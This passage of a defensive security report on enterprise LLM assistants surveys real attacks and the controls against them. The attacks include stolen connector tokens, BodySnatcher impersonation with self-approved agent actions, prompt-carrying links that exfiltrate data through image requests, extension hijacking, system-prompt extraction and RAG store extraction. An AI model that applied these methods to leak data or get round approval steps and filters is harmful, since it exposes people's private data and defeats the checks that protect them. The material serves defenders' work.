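| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The high rates for health-related text may come from repetitive wording, since many of these instructions are standard questions about symptoms. The instructions are not medical records, and Elaasar and Lopes warn against generalising to clinical notes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the three models could change with another attack.

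Exact matches may understate the leak, because a reconstruction with one wrong word can still reveal what a question was about. Reconstructions of ordinary prose scored above 87 out of 100 on a measure of similarity to the original. That measure doesn't show whether names or amounts were reconstructed correctly, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test this separately.

The attack takes little compute. Training it for OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five high-end graphics cards. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no training. The paper also notes that every reconstruction attack it compares requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. The first requirement doesn't protect a company that uses a commercial embedding model, since anyone with an account can query the same model.

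The firm's greatest risk is in short entries such as chat questions, file names and rows of the HR table. Contract passages are usually much longer than the texts in these experiments, so they should be harder to recover exactly, though an attacker may still learn their subject.

Some defences alter the embeddings. Seputis and colleagues found that adding random noise, or storing the numbers with less precision, made reconstruction harder. They prefer reduced precision because it is simpler and kept the search results useful. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't work, because it changes only the vector's length, and an attacker can undo that by rescaling the vector to a standard length, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains.

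None of these defences guarantees that an attacker can't recover the text, so the firm should protect embeddings as it protects the documents they came from. It can test that a user who can't open a document gets neither its text nor its embedding from the index, and that deleting a document removes both from the index and eventually from the backups.

### Stored connector tokens

A connector's stored token is usually an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise one application to use another without sharing a password. Anyone who holds the token can usually use it, so an attacker who steals it needs neither the password nor the second factor.

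The thefts through Salesloft Drift in August 2025 show how far this can spread. Drift was an AI chat product that many companies had connected to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the thefts, reports that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce systems, from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

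The damage extended beyond Salesforce. Google later confirmed that on 9 August the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connector to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The break-in had begun months earlier. Someone had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025, according to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*. The attacker later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. When CyberScoop reported these findings, Salesloft had not explained how the attacker breached its GitHub account.

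Victim counts differ because some measure potential exposure and others confirmed impact. Google estimated that the theft potentially exposed more than 700 organisations (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths*, 2026). By September 2025, 22 companies had confirmed that it affected them (The Hacker News, 2025).

Although Drift was a chatbot, this was a direct attack. The attacker used Drift's tokens to query Salesforce and didn't need to manipulate a model. The requests came with valid tokens, so there was no flaw in Salesforce's core platform to patch.

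Attackers used the same approach in an intrusion that Vercel, which hosts web applications, disclosed in April 2026. The intrusion started at Context AI, a maker of AI tools. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), a Vercel employee had signed up for one of these tools with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Context AI says an attacker who broke into its cloud environment probably stole the resulting OAuth token. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into Vercel's systems, and decrypted settings in which some customers had stored credentials. Context AI says Vercel was never its customer, so a list of Vercel's approved suppliers would not have included Context AI.

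In June, an attacker used an old credential from an abandoned prototype to break into Klue, a market intelligence service. The attacker added code to Klue's servers that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and other services, then used the tokens to take customer data. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) summarises an account by Huntress, a Klue customer whose business contacts and price quotes were taken.

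These cases suggest several limits on connector tokens:

- Give each token access only to the data its connector needs, and make it expire.
- Keep tokens encrypted and separate from the application's main database, so that an injection flaw doesn't expose them.
- Accept a token only from the addresses of the service that should be using it.
- Require an administrator's approval before an employee can connect a new application to company data.
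- Delete tokens and credentials that nobody uses.

The address restriction could have blocked part of the Drift theft. Google's list of the attacker's addresses includes many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Drift's servers would have had no reason to use Tor. The restriction would not stop an attacker who sends requests from the vendor's servers.

The evidence should be a current list of tokens that gives each token's owner, permissions, expiry date and last use. The firm should also practise revocation. It can revoke one connector's token and confirm that requests using it fail, including those from sessions that were already open.

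Revoking the token doesn't invalidate other credentials in the stolen data. Grubhub confirmed a breach in January 2026, months after the Drift thefts, and IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) cites reporting that the attackers had used data stolen through Drift. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that stolen keys and passwords remain valid until each customer replaces them. The firm should search its tickets, documents and chat logs for credentials, then remove and replace any it finds. Google recommends this search after a breach, but doing it beforehand leaves less for an attacker to find.

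The key the application uses to call the model also needs protection. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running a model on someone else's account. A spending limit on the key caps the cost.

### Frameworks and packages

Most LLM applications consist largely of code that other people wrote. The firm's assistant might use an open-source framework for the orchestrator, a package for each connector, and another to extract text from PDFs. This code typically runs with the application's permissions, so a flaw in one package can expose the documents, the database password and the stored tokens.

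The PDF package, for example, opens suppliers' files before the model reads any of the text. If a malformed file can make the package run an attacker's code, the attack is direct even though it arrives in a document. A filter for planted instructions would not stop it. The firm can limit the damage by running the package in an isolated process that has no tokens or network access and returns only the extracted text.

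Packages create two risks that call for opposite responses. If a legitimate package has a known flaw, the firm should install the corrected version quickly. But if an attacker takes over a package and publishes a harmful version, companies that update immediately will be the first to run it. A sensible compromise is to wait several days before installing routine updates, but to install security fixes as soon as someone confirms they are genuine. The firm should also pin the exact version and hash of every package, so that the build fails if the contents change.

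A list of packages in the source code is incomplete evidence of what is running, because packages bring in others and the deployed version may differ. The firm should generate the list from the running application and compare it daily with published security advisories. For each serious advisory, it should record when the advisory appeared and when the corrected version went live. The firm should also compare the running code with the build its developers approved. At Klue, the attacker's code was on the company's own servers, where a check of outside packages alone might not have found it.

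## Verifying who sent the request

Every permission check depends on knowing who is asking. If an attacker's request appears to come from the purchasing manager, the document store applies her permissions and returns her contracts.

An attacker can arrange this in three ways. He can make the application accept a false identity, get the manager to open a link that puts his text into her session, or get software into her browser that types for her. Sign-in fails only in the first case. In the other two the session really is hers, but nothing checks whether she wrote the request. (Theft of a connector token, described earlier, is a direct attack.)

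### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells a platform that large companies use for support tickets, equipment orders and other internal services. Employees can also reach its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams without signing in to ServiceNow. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni reported a flaw he called BodySnatcher, which let an outsider use this route to act as any employee whose email address they knew.

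When a message arrives from outside, ServiceNow has to establish which program sent it and which employee wrote it. The program identifies itself with a secret, which works like a password. ServiceNow then matches the employee to a ServiceNow account, a step called account linking.

Both checks were weak in the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The secret never changed and was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where these connections were active. Account linking required only an email address, so an attacker who supplied an employee's address was treated as that employee for the rest of the conversation, without having to pass the company's single sign-on or multi-factor authentication.

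According to AppOmni, impersonation alone let the attacker at most message support staff in the victim's name, and he wouldn't see their replies because ServiceNow sent them to a preset address. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that could start any active agent the user had permission to run, even one the company had never offered in a chat channel. ServiceNow also supplied every customer with example agents, one of which could create records in any table.

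In his demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and told this agent to create a user account and give it the administrator role. The agent's settings required approval for each step. Costello couldn't see the approval requests, but he could predict them, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval as the same false administrator. He then reset the new account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" process and signed in. Requiring single sign-on at that step would not have solved the problem, because the agent could have done further damage without him signing in.

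AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to customers who run their own (The Hacker News, 2026). It also replaced the secrets and removed the example agent. The flaw became public in January 2026. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* says ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October patch.

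AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so that ranking deserves some caution, but ServiceNow confirms the impersonation in its advisory and rates the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni also warns that customers may have built similar connections or equally powerful agents that ServiceNow's fix would not have changed.

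### Is BodySnatcher direct or indirect?

BodySnatcher began with an authentication flaw that could occur in any application, but the damage came through an AI agent. It is an indirect attack under the definitions used here, because the attacker posed as a user and got an agent to act for him. It became direct once he signed in with the new administrator account, because he could then read records without using a model.

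ServiceNow classified the weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges", according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw. That description fits the agent that could write to any table better than it fits the account linking.

The classification matters if it leads a company to the wrong fix. A filter for malicious prompts would probably have missed BodySnatcher, because a real administrator might also ask an agent to create an account. The company needs to fix the authentication and limit the agent's permissions.

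### Secrets and account linking

If the firm lets employees use its assistant from a chat program, that connection needs its own secret, which no other customer or connection shares. If a vendor supplies the assistant, the firm should ask how the vendor creates these secrets. A tester can set up two installations and present the secret from one to the other, which should reject it. The tester should then replace a secret and confirm that the old one no longer works.

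To link an account, an employee should sign in through the firm's identity provider with a second factor. The application can then store the chat program's permanent identifier for her, which is safer than matching email addresses each time. AppOmni says that requiring a second factor for linking would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. But it warns that changing the setting in ServiceNow isn't enough, because the account-linking script must also carry out the check.

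The firm should therefore test what happens when someone tries to link an account. A tester can send a question from an unlinked chat account with a colleague's email address attached. The assistant should reply only with a request to sign in. It should give the same reply to an invented address, so that an attacker can't use the replies to find out who works at the firm.

Even with strong linking, an attacker who steals the connection's secret may be able to claim the identifier of an employee who has already linked her account, so the application still needs to confirm sensitive actions separately.

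AppOmni also recommends reviewing agents before release and disabling those that nobody uses. ServiceNow can list agents that have been inactive for more than 90 days. A tester can check that an agent is available only where the firm intended by trying to start it from a channel that doesn't offer it.

### Links that carry a prompt

Many assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address. This lets a company put a link on a help page that opens the assistant with a question already filled in. The feature is dangerous when the assistant runs the prompt as soon as the page opens, because an attacker can write a prompt that runs when an employee clicks the link.

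*Reprompt* (2026), a report by the data security company Varonis, calls this "parameter-to-prompt injection". A parameter is a named value in a web address. The attack resembles Greshake and colleagues' user-driven delivery, except that the victim clicks a link instead of pasting in the text.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
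| Published | January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| What made the prompt run | Opening the link | Opening the link | Opening a link with a second, undocumented parameter |
| Data within reach | Personal details and past conversations | Company mail, calendars and files | Connected mail, files and calendars, and past conversations |

Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot, but Varonis says it did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web requests, but it covered only the first request, so Copilot sent the data when it repeated the request. The attacker's server could then send further instructions based on what it had received, so inspecting the original link would not have shown what the attacker was going to take. The theft could continue after the victim closed the tab. Microsoft patched the flaw in January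 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the same weakness in a product that searches company data. A link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. One turned image code in the answer into plain text, but only after the answer was complete, by which time the browser had already requested the image. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was Bing, which would fetch an outside address itself and so passed the data on.

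The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so web filters were unlikely to block it. Microsoft has fixed the flaw and rated it critical, although its numerical score was only 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

In CoSnitch, the usual parameter only filled in the prompt, and the user still had to press Enter. A second parameter submitted the prompt automatically. The researchers learned of this parameter from Copilot, according to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026). They asked Copilot why automatic submission was impossible and followed up on each answer until it named the parameter.

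The prompt could also save instructions in Copilot's memory, where they would remain after the victim changed her password. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited it. United Nations University gives CoSnitch's score as 8.8, which is higher than SearchLeak's even though SearchLeak exposed company data. So a firm shouldn't rely on these scores alone to decide which flaw matters most to it.

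Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a similar flaw outside Microsoft's products, in Rovo, an Atlassian assistant that can search a company's project records, documents and connected services. Rovo ran the prompt in a link without a warning or a request for confirmation, and didn't mark it as coming from the link. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's organisation, because Atlassian's site filled that in. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

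### Comparison with cross-site request forgery

These attacks resemble cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an older attack on websites. Suppose an employee is signed in to her bank and visits an attacker's page. The page makes her browser send the bank a request to transfer money. Her browser attaches the cookie that identifies her session, so the bank receives a valid request she never intended to make. The assistant has the same problem when a link supplies the prompt, because a valid session doesn't prove the user wanted to send the request.

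The standard defence against CSRF works poorly against prompt links. A bank can put an unpredictable value in its forms and require that value with every request. The attacker's page can't read the value, so the forged request fails. But a prompt link opens the assistant's genuine page, and that page's code submits the prompt with the correct value attached. Browsers can also withhold cookies from requests that other sites start, but under the usual setting they still send cookies when someone follows a link.

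A prompt link can also do more than a typical forged request. The forged request triggers one operation that the website already offers, and the attacker usually can't see the response. With a prompt, the attacker can request anything the assistant can do, and can receive the result if an outbound channel is open. If the firm closes the three channels on its map, the attacker gets no data but may still be able to make the assistant create or change something.

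The main fix is to stop the assistant from automatically submitting prompts from links. It can put the text in the input box, but the employee must press "send". The page should show the whole prompt and a notice that it came from a link, since people may otherwise send it without reading it. A safer design puts only the number of a saved prompt in the link, so an attacker can choose from the firm's own prompts but can't write a new one.

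The firm can test this by opening a link that contains a harmless question and checking the server log. No request should reach the model before the tester presses "send". The test should cover the website, the mobile app and any side panels, as well as a user who is signed out when opening the link, because the application may return to the link after sign-in and submit the prompt then. The developers should take the list of parameters from the code, because CoSnitch depended on an undocumented one.

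### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a browser. If an extension can run code on the assistant's page, it can read what the employee types, send its own prompts and copy the answers. These prompts look the same to the server as the employee's.

LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls this attack "man in the prompt". The company, which sells browser security, built two demonstrations. In the first, an extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked a question, sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the chat. In the second, an extension used the Gemini side panel in Google Workspace, which can search every email and file the user can open. The second attack worked even when the panel was closed.

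LayerX says the extensions needed no special permissions, so tools that judge extensions by their permissions would rate them as low risk. LayerX's explanation assumes that the extension can run scripts on the page, which an administrator can restrict, so the attack may not work with every extension or under all conditions. LayerX also says that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. These figures show how many people might be exposed, but not how often anyone has stolen data this way.

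Putting the assistant on a private network doesn't help, because the extension is already inside the employee's browser. A list of permissions can still help find some risky extensions. Gomez (2026) reports in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* that nearly 75% of AI browser extensions request high or critical permissions. Gomez wrote the report for Akamai, which has acquired LayerX.

An AI extension can also be the target. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension lets its model act in the browser. In May 2026, LayerX reported that any other extension could give it instructions, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* explains that the extension checked where a command came from but not what was running it. Researchers got around Anthropic's first fix within a day, although the Cloud Security Alliance now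 describes the flaw as closed.

The Cloud Security Alliance also describes ShadowPrompt, a flaw in the same extension that attackers could exploit without the user clicking anything. The extension accepted commands from any subdomain of Claude's website, and one subdomain hosted a faulty component for CAPTCHAs, the tests that check whether a visitor is human. An attacker's page could load this component in an invisible frame and use it to send commands to the extension. Anthropic has fixed this flaw too, but the Alliance points out that a browser agent still has the access that made it worth attacking.

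The firm should allow only approved extensions on work computers and stop even those from running on the assistant's page unless they need to. Chrome and Edge let administrators set both rules centrally. The firm should also review approved extensions when they change owner or request new access, because a harmless extension can become malicious in an update.

A tester can write a harmless extension that tries to put one word in the prompt field. An ordinary work computer should refuse to install it. The tester can then approve it on a test computer and confirm that it still can't write to the assistant's page. These rules don't protect personal computers that the firm doesn't manage, so the firm should also check that those computers can't open the assistant.

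### Delegated identity for agents

When an assistant acts for an employee, the systems it uses should be able to identify both. If the assistant uses a broad account of its own, the document store can't identify the employee. If it uses the employee's full session, it can do everything she can, and the logs won't distinguish its actions from hers.

Delegated identity avoids both problems by giving the assistant a token that names the employee and the assistant. The token also limits what the assistant can do and for how long. OAuth has a standard way to exchange one token for another and record both identities. For the purchasing manager's question about delivery dates, it could work as follows:

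1. The manager signs in, and the orchestrator receives her pass.
2. The orchestrator asks the identity provider to exchange the pass for a narrower token.
3. The identity provider issues a token that names the manager and the assistant, and lets the assistant read the purchasing folders for five minutes.
4. The document store checks the token before it returns anything.

The store should allow an action only if it is within the manager's permissions, the assistant's permissions and the limits of the task:

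allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. In BodySnatcher, the attacker impersonated an administrator and the agent could write to any table, so neither set restricted the attacker much. If ServiceNow had limited the agent to creating support tickets, it could not have created an administrator account, even for a real administrator.

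The task's limits also have to come from somewhere the attacker can't control. If the orchestrator works out the task from the prompt, an attacker who writes the prompt in a link also decides what the token allows. It is safer to set the limits according to the feature the employee opened. A page for checking deliveries, for example, can always issue a token that excludes the HR table. This is harder for a general chat box, where an employee may legitimately ask about anything.

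The orchestrator should keep the token out of the context, since the model could otherwise include it in an answer. The firm can test the token with requests like these:

| Token | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid token for the purchasing folders | Read a contract the manager may open | Accept |
| The same token after five minutes | Read the same contract | Reject |
| Valid token for the purchasing folders | Read a contract in the legal department's folder | Reject |
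| Token that allows only reading | Save a file | Reject |
| Token for the document store | Read mail | Reject |
| Token issued to the assistant | The same contract, requested by another program | Reject |

The last test will fail with an ordinary token. To pass, the assistant must also prove that it has a secret key tied to the token. After the accepted request, the tester should check that the log names both the manager and the assistant.

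Delegated tokens don't correct a false sign-in. If an attacker signs in as the manager, the identity provider will issue him a valid token in her name. The token's narrow limits only reduce what he can do with it.

### Confirming sensitive actions

BodySnatcher shows how a confirmation step can fail. The agent asked for approval, but it accepted the answer from the same channel as the original request, and the attacker controlled that channel. A prompt from a link could similarly contain the approval in advance.

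The application's own code should therefore request the confirmation and check the response, without relying on the model to decide whether the employee has agreed. The request should show the exact action, including the recipient and the data. For especially sensitive actions, the employee should confirm on a separate device, such as her phone. A malicious browser extension can click a button or change the text next to it, but it can't normally approve a request on her phone.

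The firm should reserve these requests for actions such as changing permissions, exporting many records or sending private data outside the company. Most testers in the Anthropic study described earlier approved a clearly dangerous command, and asking more often is unlikely to make people more careful.

Each approval should cover one action and expire after a few minutes. A tester can approve sending a file to one recipient and then change the recipient, which should cancel the approval. Reusing the original approval should also fail, and typing "yes" in the chat should have no effect.

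## Limiting what a signed-in user can extract

An attacker can be a legitimate user signed in under his own name. For example, a warehouse worker might ask the assistant what his manager earns. If he gets the figure, either he was wrongly given permission to read the document containing it, or the application fetched a document he had no permission to read and relied on the model to withhold the figure.

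When an assistant reveals a document that a worker shouldn't see, a tester can find the cause by trying to open the document from the worker's account. If it opens, the firm has given the worker too much access. If it doesn't, the application has bypassed the document store's permissions. Fixing the application's permission filter solves only the second problem, because even a perfect filter will return a payroll file that somebody shared with the whole company.

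### Permissions that are too broad

Before the firm had an assistant, a salary spreadsheet mistakenly kept in a folder open to all 2,000 employees was fairly safe because few people knew where to look. The assistant searches by meaning, so it can find the spreadsheet for any employee who asks about pay, whatever the file is called.

The firm should list every folder and mailbox that is accessible to an all-staff group or through a public link, search them for salaries, contracts and passwords, and ask each owner to restrict access. During the review, it can keep doubtful folders out of the assistant's index so that the assistant can't find them, although employees can still browse to them.

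A tester can use an account with no special role to ask about pay, dismissals and planned acquisitions, and record which documents the application retrieves. Any sensitive document retrieved this way needs narrower permissions.

A public chatbot's shared store should contain only text the company would publish, because any customer can question the chatbot. Separate code should look up customers' orders, taking the customer number from the verified sign-in. If the model supplies the number instead, a customer may be able to get somebody else's order by asking for it.

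### Why a system prompt is not an access control

If a search puts a salary spreadsheet into the model's context, the system prompt's instruction not to reveal confidential material may be the only thing protecting it.

An access control compares a verified identity with a rule and gives the same result every time. A model's response can change with the wording of the request, and the model can't check a claim such as "I work in HR".

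In a direct prompt injection, a user might claim that the rules have changed, or ask for a translation of the document instead of the document itself. The user can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 87%.

Users can extract the system prompt too. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained the system prompt of every custom GPT they tested (a custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a customer has set up with its own instructions and files). Developers should therefore put nothing in a system prompt that users mustn't read. This includes passwords, and it can include lists of forbidden topics, because an instruction not to discuss the closure of a warehouse reveals that closure.

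A tester can check whether the firm depends on its system prompt for access control by deleting the confidentiality instruction in a test copy and repeating the access tests. The assistant's tone may change, but no user should be able to get information from a document he couldn't open before.

### Where to filter by permission

Suppose the warehouse worker asks how pay will change next year. He is allowed to read six of the ten most relevant passages in the store. The other four come from confidential HR files. The table shows what happens to those four, assuming that their permission labels are correct and that any filter placed before the model works correctly.

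| When the application checks permissions | Forbidden passages fetched | Forbidden passages the model reads | What the worker can learn from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the search | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| After the search, before the model | 4 | 0 | Possibly that they exist |
| After the answer | 4 | 4 | Any fact the check fails to recognise |
| Never, with only a system prompt | 4 | 4 | Anything the model reveals |

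In the first row, the search considers only passages the worker may read. It returns the six and the next four he may read, so he loses nothing useful.

In the second row, the application fetches all ten and removes four, so the model has less material. A message saying "four results hidden" would reveal to the worker that HR has files on the subject. The forbidden text may also appear in the application's logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this pattern the easiest to build and the weakest, because a single faulty filter lets the forbidden passage reach the model.

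*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, cites a test in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. That figure describes the handling of passages, so it doesn't mean that 86.1% of answers leaked something. In another test cited in the survey, having the database enforce permissions on each row cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, though the true rate could still be about 0.3%. A better reason to enforce permissions in the database is that it applies a fixed rule before any text leaves the store.

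A check on the model's answer has to catch confidential information even when the model rewords it. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a document the model was allowed to use but not quote. It stopped all copying of passages 20 tokens long. But an attacker who adapted each question to the previous reply still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three questions.

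Some developers use another language model to judge which users may read which documents. *ARBITER* (2025) describes such a filter and concludes that it isn't ready for deployment. The filter made the right decision 85% of the time on artificial roles and documents. On a combined measure of missed and false alarms, it scored 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. A language model may help find documents with doubtful labels, but ordinary code should make the access decision.

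*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines several methods in its main example. The search filters passages by their stored labels, a second check runs before the passages reach the model, and the most restricted material is kept in its own collection. Separate collections isolate data best, but they take more storage, and a single search can't cover them all. The firm in the example could reasonably keep HR files in a separate collection and leave purchasing documents in the main index.

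### Stale permissions, shared caches and mixed summaries

An index usually holds copies of permissions, which can go out of date. Suppose an HR clerk moves to the purchasing department on Monday, but the index updates its permissions only on Sunday night. For six days, the document store will block her from opening the HR files while the assistant continues to quote them to her.

Changes to documents cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the index divides a handbook into 400 passages and stores the permissions with each, one permission change requires 400 updates. If the process is interrupted, half the handbook can be left under the old rule.

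A safer design stores the document's identifier with each passage and checks the current permission in the source system before passing the text to the model. This check slows answers, so the firm might use it only for sensitive folders. A tester can remove an employee's access to a document and then ask the assistant about it every minute. The real delay is the time until the assistant stops using the document, regardless of the update schedule.

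According to Liu and colleagues, some vector indexes mark an embedding as deleted without removing it, so an attacker with access to the index can try to reconstruct the text until the company rebuilds the index.

A cache can also bypass the permission filter. To save money, an application may store an answer and reuse it when somebody asks the same question. If it looks up answers by the question alone, the warehouse worker can receive an answer the model wrote for an HR clerk, because no search takes place and the filter never runs. Caches that match questions by meaning make this more likely, since the two employees don't need to use the same words.

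The firm can give each user a separate cache, or share only answers drawn entirely from documents that everyone may read. It also has to discard cached answers when permissions change. It can test the cache by asking a question as an HR clerk, asking it again as a warehouse worker, and comparing the sources.

An application should set a summary's permissions so that only people who can read every source can read the summary. If 50 people can read one report, eight can read another and five can read both, only those five should see a summary of the two. Giving the summary the permissions of the folder where the application saves it could expose the more restricted report. Requiring access to every source may leave a summary of 20 reports with no permitted readers. Writing a separate summary for each reader avoids this but requires more model calls.

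The same applies when several people share a conversation. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the application must check the permissions of everyone involved. If the purchasing manager asks the assistant to draft an email to a supplier, the application must check the supplier's permissions as well as hers. The paper similarly argues that a model fine-tuned, or trained further, on a company's documents should inherit their restrictions, because no search filter can remove what the model has memorised.

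Some stores also link facts in a graph, so a search can move from a supplier to a contract and then to the employee who signed it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks authorisation at every step. Checking only the starting point would let a user reach a restricted record through a permitted one.

### Extracting a store by asking questions

Even a correct permission filter lets a user copy everything they are allowed to read, one answer at a time. This matters to a company that sells access to its documents or has an employee about to join a competitor.

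Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, established the basic method, in which each request combines text to steer the search with an instruction to repeat whatever the search returns. They tested it on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 medical conversations, using two Llama chat models and GPT-3.5. With GPT-3.5, 116 of 250 requests produced answers that copied at least 20 tokens from the emails. When requests targeted personal details such as phone numbers, the larger Llama model returned 256 such details.

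In the same month, Qi, Zhang and colleagues reported tests on ten open models and on custom GPTs. All 25 randomly chosen GPTs leaked stored text within two requests. With 100 requests, the researchers copied 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). The lower percentage was the larger amount of text, so a recovery rate means little without the size of the store.

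Newer attacks use each answer to plan the next request. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the words of an already extracted passage until its embedding is far from those of earlier requests, which directs the search towards unseen parts of the store. The paper tests the attack on stores of 1,000 passages, first without a filter and then with Llama Guard 3, a moderation model that checked both the input and the answer.

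| Model and store | Requests | Recovered without filter | Recovered with filter | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, biomedical texts | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Wikipedia | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a general RAG dataset | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, COVID-19 research | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scientific papers | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

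In the second row, the filter blocked two in five requests, yet the attacker still recovered half the store, so the number of blocked requests is a poor measure of protection. However, the models tested were small open ones from 2024, and a passage counted as recovered if it was similar enough to the original, even with some errors. Many company stores are also far larger than 1,000 passages. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026), which proposes another attack, describes the recovery rates of existing attacks as typically low.

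An attacker can extract information from documents without asking for copies of them. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes RAGCrawler, which asks ordinary-looking questions and uses a graph of what it has learned to choose the next one. With GPT-4o-mini, it covered 46.5% to 79.9% of the information in each of four document collections in 1,000 questions, while an older attack that openly requested copies got nothing. The attacker may not have the documents' exact wording.

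*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences, with generators including GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. One defence used a model to reject suspicious requests, and another added a system prompt forbidding the disclosure of private text. Both worked against most attacks that demanded copies of text. Neither was very effective against IKEA, an attack made up of natural questions, although IKEA also obtained less verbatim text. Telling the model to summarise reduced copying in every attack, but a summary can still contain the fact an attacker wants.

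The fourth defence discarded passages that were only weakly related to the request. A strict threshold stopped nearly all the attacks, but the search also missed many passages that honest users needed. Liu and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which the quality score for ordinary answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

Better models may refuse more demands for copies, but attackers can also extract data through ordinary questions, which the application exists to answer. A company can limit how many questions each user asks. In the SNAPRAG experiments, recovering half a store took between 208 and 997 requests. A cap of 50 a day would make that take five to 20 days, long enough for someone to notice. The cap also restricts employees with heavy workloads, and on a public chatbot an attacker can open more accounts.

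Defenders should be cautious about published success rates. Of the 118 defence papers Liu and colleagues reviewed, 92% reported an improvement, but only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies, and only 16 considered attacks by authorised users.

### Multi-stage inference

The preprint by Balashov and colleagues concerns an attacker who tries to extract one secret without openly asking for it. The attacker may be an employee or an outsider with access to the assistant. He knows roughly how the system works, but not its system prompt or the contents of its confidential files, and he chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. The assistant has a system prompt with instructions against disclosure, a detector for known injections and a filter on its answers.

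An attacker's progress can be measured in bits, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can reveal. If the secret contains *H* bits and each answer reveals at most *b*, the attacker needs at least *H*/*b* questions. A random nine-digit code has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits, so 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify it.

The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on truthful answers, and a model may refuse or guess. In one of the proposed attacks, the model fills in a missing word from a confidential report, and the attacker has no obvious way to tell whether the word came from the report or was a plausible guess.

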